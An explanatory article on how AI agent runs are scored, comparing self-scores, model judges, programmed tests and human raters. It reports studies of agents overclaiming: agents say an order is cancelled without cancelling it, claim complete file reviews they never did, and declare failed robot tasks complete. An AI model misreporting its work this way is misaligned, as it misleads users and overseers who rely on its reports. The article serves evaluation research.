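# Self-scoring and independent raters in the evaluation of AI agents

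## What it means to score an agent, and who can do the scoring

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. People who build, buy or regulate agents compare them mainly by success rate, the share of attempted tasks that an agent completes. Someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and wrong decisions make the success rate wrong. Each decision is a score, and whoever or whatever makes it is a scorer.

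Suppose an AI agent handles customer service for an online shop, and a customer asks it to cancel an order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks like this one, and its rules for the shop specify the steps. The agent must check that the order's status is "pending", have the customer confirm the order number and give a reason, and then call a tool that changes the status to "cancelled" and triggers a refund. Now suppose the agent looks up the order, collects the confirmation, and tells the customer that the order is cancelled and the money will arrive in five to seven business days. If it never called the cancellation tool, the order is still pending in the database.

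The agent's message is a claim, the database entry is the recorded state of the world, and the scorer's verdict depends on which of these the scorer checks. Someone who reads only the closing message will probably pass this run, while someone who queries the database will fail it. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight booking, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent wrote. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for a failed run that the agent reports as a success, and found that such runs made up 3% to 76% of failures, depending on the setting.

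The full record of a run, with every action, tool result and message, is its trajectory. In the order example, the trajectory exposes the false report because it contains no cancellation call. A report of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do is an overclaim. But an agent can also do the work, check it, and still be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty software systems, includes a task designed so that an outside process restored the database fault about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved, each time after a real test had succeeded in the gap before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed the checks on the final outcome. An agent can also complete its task and still misdescribe what it saw or built, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026)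 notes.

Final-state evaluation, which compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave behind, also has limits. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) lists some of what it overlooks, such as efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Yao and colleagues call a pass on their own check "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the right database. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

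### Two meanings of "reliability"

An agent's reliability concerns its behaviour over repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how much harm the failures do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, says that an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time does not reliably succeed at it, because any given attempt may fail. Yao and colleagues measure consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts was about 25%.

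Ratings are reliable if they are reproducible, meaning that a second rater (a person who assigns scores), or the same rater a week later, would give the same run the same label. Reliable ratings can still be inaccurate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic for measuring agreement between two raters. It divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

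Errors in the ratings feed straight into the measured reliability of the agent. Suppose that an agent attempts one task 100 times, succeeding 60 times and failing 40 times. A scorer passes all 60 successes but also passes half of the failures, perhaps because those runs ended with a confident message. It counts 60 + 20 = 80 passes, and the reported success rate is 80%. The general rule, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out for language models that act as scorers, is:

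reported rate = (true success rate × share of successes passed) + (true failure rate × share of failures passed)

Here that gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The 20 extra passes also make the agent look more consistent than it is. If its attempts are independent, its real chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.6³, or about 22%, but the reported rate would give 0.8³, or about 51%. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1 and an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. In this example, the agent's true consistency score is 0.04, but the score calculated from the scorer's verdicts is 0.36.

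A lenient scorer inflates the scores of weak agents most, because they have more failures for it to pass. If a scorer passes every success and half of all failures, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time gets a reported rate of 60%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 95%, so a gap of 70 points shrinks to 35. A scorer that also rejects some successes can either overstate or understate an agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. It overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any true rate above that.

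Anyone who knows a scorer's error rates can calculate the true success rate, in this case (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Finding those error rates requires runs whose true results are known, and the rates may not carry over from one agent to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models grade two other models' answers to biology questions, and the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler corrected both results with the same error rates, the comparison could favor the worse model with high confidence.

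Scoring the 100 runs a second time would expose the problem only if the scorer's errors vary between rounds. If it has a 50% chance of passing each failed run, the second round will disagree with the first on about 20 of the 100 runs, and anyone who compares the two will notice. If it passes the same 20 failures every time, the second round will match the first exactly, and so will the verdicts of any other scorer with the same weakness. The reported rate is 80% either way. Perfectly repeatable scores can still lack validity, meaning they may not measure what the evaluator set out to measure.

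### Rubrics, reference standards and blinding

Two raters may answer "Did the agent cancel the order?" differently if the agent cancelled it without asking the customer first. A rubric, the written criteria by which a scorer judges the work, can settle such cases in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, that evaluators develop with experts in the subject. It also warns that the decision to automate scoring can push evaluators towards measuring what is easy to score automatically, which threatens validity however precisely the rubric is worded.

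Testing a scorer requires a reference standard, which is a set of verdicts that the tester treats as correct. The figure of 60 real successes in the example above depends on one. In Yao and colleagues' test, the standard is a goal database that people prepared beforehand. For work without such a clear end state, the standard is usually human judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human ones on a representative sample. Lee and colleagues go further and define the truth as what people judge it to be, assuming that the people either agree or have a way to settle disagreements.

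A standard that is treated as correct can still contain errors. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive software setup. Mistakes in an answer key can also distort measurements of reliability. Researchers at Princeton University found that grading errors in τ-bench made some agents look overconfident when they had been confident and right.

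Blinding means keeping from a scorer any information that could sway the verdict, such as which model did the work or what another scorer decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, used human labels to check a model acting as judge. The labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulled the labels towards it. In such a design, agreement between the people and the judge partly reflects the judge's influence on the labels.

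### The possible scorers

Scoring takes the fewest resources when the agent does it itself, ending a run by stating whether it succeeded or how likely success is. A fresh copy of the same model, with no memory of the run, can also score it by reading the trajectory or the result. Both scores are best described as self-scores. An evaluator can instead give the trajectory to a different model, perhaps from another company. A fresh copy or a different model used as a scorer is called a model judge. A programmed test is ordinary code that inspects the result, such as a query that looks up the order's status.

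People can also score runs, and it matters who employs them. They may be the developer's own staff, who know the agent well, or outsiders, who range from paid crowd workers to specialists in the subject of the task. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

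### Four parts of independence

Chowdhury's complaint is that the developer gains from a good result. But independence requires more than having no stake in the result, because a scorer with nothing to gain can still be a poor check on the agent.

Authorship is the simplest part: did the scorer do the work that it is now judging?

Shared errors are harder to see. In the τ-bench shop, an agent may not cancel an order once it has modified the items in it. If a model misreads that rule and cancels anyway, a fresh copy that had no part in the work may well misread it in the same way and pass the run. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing agents, describes this as correlation between the faults that each party misses. Suppose the agent and the scorer each miss one fault in five. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss a given fault 4% of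 the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. With a correlation of 1, this rises to 20%, and the scorer catches nothing that the agent missed.

Information is the evidence a scorer uses to reach a verdict. If the scorer relies on the agent's summary, any errors in the summary carry over into the score. Reading the trajectory is better, and a scorer who queries the database doesn't have to trust the agent's account at all.

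On conflicts of interest, the same proposal grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. Most outside audits of algorithms are currently of this third kind. The highest grade goes to an auditor that another party appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access.

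| Scorer | Authorship | Shared errors | Information | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Did the work | Shares all of them | Its own account, plus any checks it runs | Its developer gains from a pass |
| A fresh copy of the model | Did not do this run | Likely to share most | Whatever the evaluator supplies | Depends on who runs it |
| A different model | Separate | May share some | Whatever the evaluator supplies | Depends on who runs it |
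| A programmed test | Separate, unless the agent wrote it | Has its programmer's errors instead | The recorded state, where one exists | Depends on who wrote it |
| The developer | Built the agent, did not do the run | May share assumptions with the agent | Usually the fullest access | Gains from a high score |
| Outside people | Separate | Mostly different from a model's | Whatever access they get | None, if their pay and future work do not depend on the result |

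The type of scorer determines only some of these entries. An outside rater who has no stake in the result and did none of the work would still pass the uncancelled order if they saw only the agent's closing message. A developer who publishes the trajectories and the test code lets others check the scoring for bias.

There are three broad views about who should decide which runs succeeded. The first is that the agent or another copy of its model can decide, because the agent has already seen everything in the run and asking takes almost no extra resources. The second is that the decision should go to an automatic scorer that had no part in the work, either a programmed test or a different model. The third is that independent people should decide, or at least provide the verdicts used to test the automatic scorers.

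## The case for letting an agent estimate its own success

An agent that has just finished a task has better access to the run than any outside scorer. The text it works from contains every command, error message and search result, including the approaches it tried and dropped. A rater would have to read all of that to know as much about the run. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), web-research agents took about 32 steps per question on one benchmark, and some runs reached the 80-step limit.

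Asking the agent also takes little extra computation. Li and colleagues had their agents attach a confidence figure from 0 to 100 to each step, which adds a few words of output. Developers can therefore do this over a million runs, and in live use, where no answer key exists.

Checking a solution may also be easier than producing one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that solving a problem requires finding a chain of deductions from the question to the answer, while checking a solution only requires confirming that each link holds. A model that often fails to find a correct solution might still recognise one. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), most research on self-improving models implicitly assumes that checking is easier, but this assumption is fragile when the checker makes mistakes, and on some kinds of task models generate better than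 they verify.

If the argument holds, an evaluator could average an agent's own estimates to get a success rate without an outside scorer. A company could also accept the runs the agent is confident about and send the rest to a person. The estimates would have to meet different requirements for each use.

### Calibration and discrimination

The average of an agent's estimates of its own success is a trustworthy success rate if the estimates are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success do succeed. If an agent gives 50 runs an 80% chance and 40 succeed, it is calibrated at that level. If only 20 succeed, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, where 0 is a perfect score. To calculate it, researchers group runs with similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate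 and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each group.

Choosing which runs to accept requires discrimination, meaning that successes should get higher estimates than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

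In an example with five runs, two succeed, with estimates of 90% and 70%, and three fail, with estimates of 80%, 60% and 50%. These runs form six pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

This agent ranks its runs well but is badly overconfident, since its estimates average 70% and it succeeds in only 40% of runs. If it had instead answered 40% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would be no help in choosing between runs.

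### Self-evaluation and self-correction, 2022–2023

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then estimate the probability that a given answer was right. The estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did this better. The estimates were also well calibrated, as long as the prompt included examples from the same test. The researchers concluded that verification was improving faster than generation. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This worked on familiar kinds of question and partly on new ones, where the predictions were poorly calibrated. The researchers noted that models tend to find their own answers plausible, which makes self-scoring difficult.

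The following year, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with no other model or person involved. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, such as making code more readable and writing better replies in a dialogue. But on mathematics problems the gain was at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gains exceeded five points, so the models could correct some errors that they had failed to find.

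Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much some earlier successes depended on outside help. Several methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, two rounds of self-review lowered accuracy to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, because it often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also reran a Self-Refine task in which the model had to include a long list of concepts in its text. When the initial instructions stated the requirements clearly, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

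Models have improved since then, but getting better at solving problems does not automatically make them better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested how well each could judge another model's solutions. Training in solving changed judging accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training in judging raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Models can therefore learn to check solutions, but these models learned from labels that a program produced by comparing each solution with a reference answer.

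### Estimates before, during and after the work

An agent's success depends on a long series of actions, and a single wrong one can spoil the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' estimates of their own success on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The average task requires editing 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three leading models of early 2026, attempted the tasks.

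The model that did the work also made the estimates, at three stages. Before the work, a copy of the model read the task and explored the existing code. During the work, the model assessed the trajectory so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, a fresh copy read the task and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and could explore the modified software. The estimating copies could read files but not run the tests. The researchers also tried a version of the final review in which the copy had to look for bugs before estimating.

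| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

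All three models greatly overestimated their success, whether they estimated it before or after the work. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%. A company that accepted every patch with an estimate of 70% or higher would therefore accept most of the failures.

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, citing the difficulty of finding the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

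With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Claude's AUROC of 0.64 before the work has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that seeing less leads to better estimates. But there is no sign that seeing the finished patch improved the estimates, and it should have improved them a great deal if checking a patch were much easier than producing one.

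A low estimate made during the work may not mean that the agent has noticed a failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17% as its runs progressed, ending below its true success rate. But its AUROC at the last checkpoint was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and its confidence had fallen slightly more on the successful runs (46 points) than on the failed ones (38 points).

### Looking for bugs and recalibrating

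Defenders of self-scoring can reply that the reviewers were asked the wrong question. A reviewer who has to say whether a patch is correct may look for reasons to approve it. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue's search return an extra identifier. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs followed the code further, found that a later step would drop the identifier from the results, and gave the patch 25%.

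This helped on average. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but the cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. Every model was still overconfident by at least 20 points.

Part of the improvement came from a general drop in the estimates. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, without making it better at telling them apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad patches are consistent with a real gain in discrimination, but neither model's difference is statistically significant.

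If an agent's estimates are merely too high, recalibration can correct them afterwards by fitting a rule that converts reported confidence into actual success rates. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to estimates whose outcomes are known. It cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below what looking for bugs achieved.

Recalibration doesn't change the ranking, though. In the five-run example above, subtracting 30 points from each estimate lowers the average to 40%, which matches the success rate. The successes now have estimates of 60% and 40%, and the failures have 50%, 30% and 20%. One failure still ranks above one success, so the AUROC is still 0.83. Li and colleagues point out that any correction that keeps the estimates in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. GPT's reviews have an AUROC of 0.58, so recalibrating them mostly moves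 every estimate close to 35%, which is accurate on average but gives very little information about any particular patch.

Like the correction for a scorer's error rates, recalibration requires runs with known outcomes. Nobody could know that GPT's 73% should become 35% without running the benchmark's tests. A correction that works for one model may also not work for another. GPT's estimates after the work were nearly 40 points too high, but subtracting 40 points from Gemini's average of 77% gives 37%, while its true rate was 22%. *Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar spread on command-line tasks, where models estimated their chances from the task description alone. All of them were overconfident, by between 13 points for the large model GLM-5.2 and 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

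Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the reviewers were too generous because the patches came from copies of themselves. They had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own, with 25 in each comparison. Both reviewers preferred GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. Some of this preference may have been deserved, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini. But all four averages were far too high, so favouritism can't be the main explanation, and using a different model as the reviewer did not fix the overconfidence.

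### When the agent that did the work gives the estimate

A stronger objection to this experiment is that it left out the main advantage of self-scoring, which is that the agent that wrote the patch had seen every step. The final reviewer was a fresh copy that saw only the task and the patch and could not run code.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) mainly studies whether agents can judge how long tasks take, but its preliminary studies also collected self-scores on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The official score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score from 0 to 100 for their own work before they stopped. Both overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their self-scores had little correlation with the official ones.

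Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the question "How well did you do?" in the same session, after finishing the task. Sol consistently overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs that had passed fewer than half of the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, and gave 86% to two runs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On one especially hard task, rebuilding the PHP programming language, both models recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

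The question was vague, since "how well" need not mean the share of hidden tests passed. A clearer question might have narrowed some of these gaps, but it is unlikely to have turned 70% into 7%. Opus 5's tendency to underrate itself is good news for anyone worried about inflated claims, but it makes recalibration harder. Subtracting 20 points from every self-score would suit Opus 4.8 but make Opus 5 look far worse than it is.

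The best evidence for self-scoring comes from Li and colleagues. They tested five models on three sets of difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches, and compared the agent's confidence at its final step with whether its answer was right. The average AUROC was 0.85, much higher than any in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Stated confidence also predicted correctness better than measures derived from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. On a set of command-line tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 across the three models tested.

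One likely reason these agents did so much better is the type of task. When an agent searches for a person who fits several clues and never finds one, the record of its search is full of evidence that it failed, whereas a faulty patch can look complete. An agent can also raise its AUROC by recognising which questions are hard, even if it can't tell its good attempts at a question from its bad ones.

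Timing also mattered. Halfway through the research runs, no confidence measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to how often agents change direction. On one benchmark, 87% of the runs contained at least one explicit switch to a new line of search. An agent's confidence in a lead it will soon abandon is a poor guide to whether its final answer is correct.

Even at the end, the agents were overconfident, estimating a 65% chance of success on average when their success rate was 31%. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that treats any run with final confidence below 90% as a failure. Of the runs the rule rejected, 88% had failed, and it caught 76% of all failures. At the average failure rate of 62%, the rule would catch about 47 failures in 100 runs and miss 15. It would also accept about 32 successes, so roughly a third of the accepted runs would be failures.

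An agent's estimate of its own success is accurate enough to be useful for some purposes. Li and colleagues found that restarting a task when the agent's final confidence was low produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, with a similar number of steps. A needless retry only wastes some computing, so a developer can tolerate many errors in the estimate. Someone who publishes a success rate, or lets an agent issue refunds without review, can tolerate far fewer.

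Self-assessment is harder still when the task has no clear sign of failure. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent answer yes-or-no research questions about 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each dataset, with small changes that should not have affected its answer, such as different column names. They ran it another 100 times on data shuffled to remove any real relationship. The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in the shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

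A supervising agent then read each analysis and its code, and estimated how many of 100 repeats, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. The researchers compared these estimates with what the other runs had concluded. The correlation was 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data, where 1 means that the estimates put the analyses in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis. Although the experiment measured the stability of conclusions rather than their truth, the estimates were least informative on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most valuable.

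The remaining option is to train agents to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model that carried out simulated household, text-adventure and shopping tasks. At each step the agent stated its confidence *c* that the whole task would succeed, as a number from 0 to 1, and part of its reward was:

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *Y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that states 0.9 and fails gets a reward of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while one that states 0.3 and fails gets 0.91. On average, the agent gets the most reward by stating its true chance of success.

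Training on recorded runs raised the agent's AUROC from close to 0.5 in all three settings to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Some of that gain is less impressive because a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in the first two settings. After removing the influence of both, Hathidara still found AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training. When the agent trained on live tasks instead, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of task success. It became good at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, but still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

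The training depends on *Y*, which the agent can't supply. In these experiments, the simulated environments supplied it by recording whether the agent reached its goal. To train the online shop's agent the same way, a developer would need a database query or a person to check which orders it had actually cancelled.

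## How often agents report success when they have failed

Few people ask an agent how likely it is that it succeeded. Most decide whether to check its work by reading its closing message, which might say that the refund has gone through or that the bug is fixed. Agents' numerical estimates of their own success are usually too high, but readers can at least see from an estimate of 70% that the work may have failed, which they can't see from a message that just says "Done".

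A false success and an overclaim can each occur without the other. Suppose an agent says it fixed a software bug and ran every test. If it never ran the tests, it has overclaimed, even if the fix works. If it ran them all but the bug still occurs in a case that no test covers, the run is a false success without an overclaim.

Each therefore needs its own reference standard. An evaluator can detect a false success by checking the final state of the world. Reading a file doesn't change that state, so an evaluator who doubts that the agent read it has to check the trajectory. But the trajectory doesn't always show whether the work had its intended effect.

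### Claims of success and the final state

Most of Advani's study uses τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Advani took 9,876 recorded runs from its public leaderboard, in which eight models attempted airline, retail and telecom tasks. By the benchmark's check of the final state, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

Advani searched the agents' closing messages to the customer in the failed runs for two lists of phrases. One list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set". The other contained admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human agent". A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second as an honest failure. Advani labelled a message ambiguous if it matched both lists or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361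 ambiguous runs.

Phrase matching is crude, so Advani compared the labels with human judgement on 200 failed runs, half from each of the two clear groups. The annotators read each whole trajectory and labelled it before seeing the automatic label. Their labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases. This check left out the ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of all failures. False successes make up between 36% and 56% of failures, depending on how many of the ambiguous runs are counted among them.

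The share of failures that agents reported as successes was 45% in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that a second party who can verify the work may suppress false claims. That is plausible, since a customer can tell an agent that announces a repair too early that nothing has changed. But only the telecom tasks had such a customer, they produced only 15 false successes, and they differed from the other tasks in other ways.

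Models differed just as much. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the runs Advani inspected, Qwen reasoned about why the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

The second part of the study uses a status recorded by the agent instead of phrase matching. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, an agent can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Programmed tests then determine whether it succeeded. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they filled in the field.

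This figure covers a narrow selection of runs. Advani excluded runs in which the agent wrote nothing, as well as two of the four agent designs, whose entries were useless as self-assessments because those agents never wrote "fail". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2023 or 2024.

Much newer models also report success after failing at robot tasks. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) control simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or inserting a graphics card. The agents decided when a task was complete, and a separate program scored the physical outcome without showing them the result. Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

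In most of these cases, the agent already had evidence that it had failed. Bai and colleagues took the false claims from 23 of the tasks and showed a fresh model the last camera images that the agent had received. The fresh model recognised the failure in 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had usually made the claim without looking at the scene again.

### Claims about the work and the trajectory

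Checking the final state works for tasks that change something. Many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or auditing code, produce only a report, and the reader wants to know how thorough the review was. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduce OverclaimBench, a benchmark for such tasks. Its five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release decision, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents. The instructions asked the agent to say how it scoped its review.

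All the files in each scenario fit within the amount of text that each proprietary model could handle at once. Smyth and colleagues used a program to measure coverage. For each file, they listed the lines that appeared nowhere else in the scenario, and they counted the file as touched if any of those lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent had used. This standard is generous because an agent got credit for a whole long file even if it saw only one of those lines, or if it delegated the reading to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction.

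Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs. In the remaining incomplete runs, the agent admitted that its review was partial.

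These totals pool 1,140 runs by twelve models. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each running in its own company's software. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all ran in Claude Code. In the per-model counts, the proprietary models did somewhat worse as a group. 72% of their runs were incomplete and 83% of those were misleading, compared with 61% and 75% for the open-weight models. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports among its incomplete runs, at 59%, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%. Gemini 3.1 Pro contributed only 40 runs because it refused the three scenarios involving code.

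Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and falsely reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of a payments service, "not a sample", when it had touched 175. Other reports misled by omission. GPT-5.6-terra correctly stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but left out that it had never looked inside 85 of them. On another run, Opus 5 candidly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap in its report.

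Whether a misleading report counts as an omission or an explicit false claim depends on how the judge reads the text. When Smyth and colleagues repeated the judging eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about this distinction, so they hardly affect the 80.4% figure. The judge did not decide which files counted as touched.

To test whether agents that left files unread also missed important problems, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have reported, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

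The false claim did not cause the misses, though. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those admissions came from the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot. Finding a defect depended mainly on reading the right lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others. The false claim does harm after the review, because it hides from readers that someone still needs to finish the work.

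### Reports from real projects

Unlike OverclaimBench, which is a designed test, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* draws on SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and the agents they were using for their own work. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After removing texts that were not reports of work, they had 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

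"Unfaithful" covers more than overclaiming. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support, even though it might have been true. They did not count the mere absence of a test against the agent, and they left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing. Reports with unresolved claims stayed in the total of 435, so the real share of unfaithful reports could be higher.

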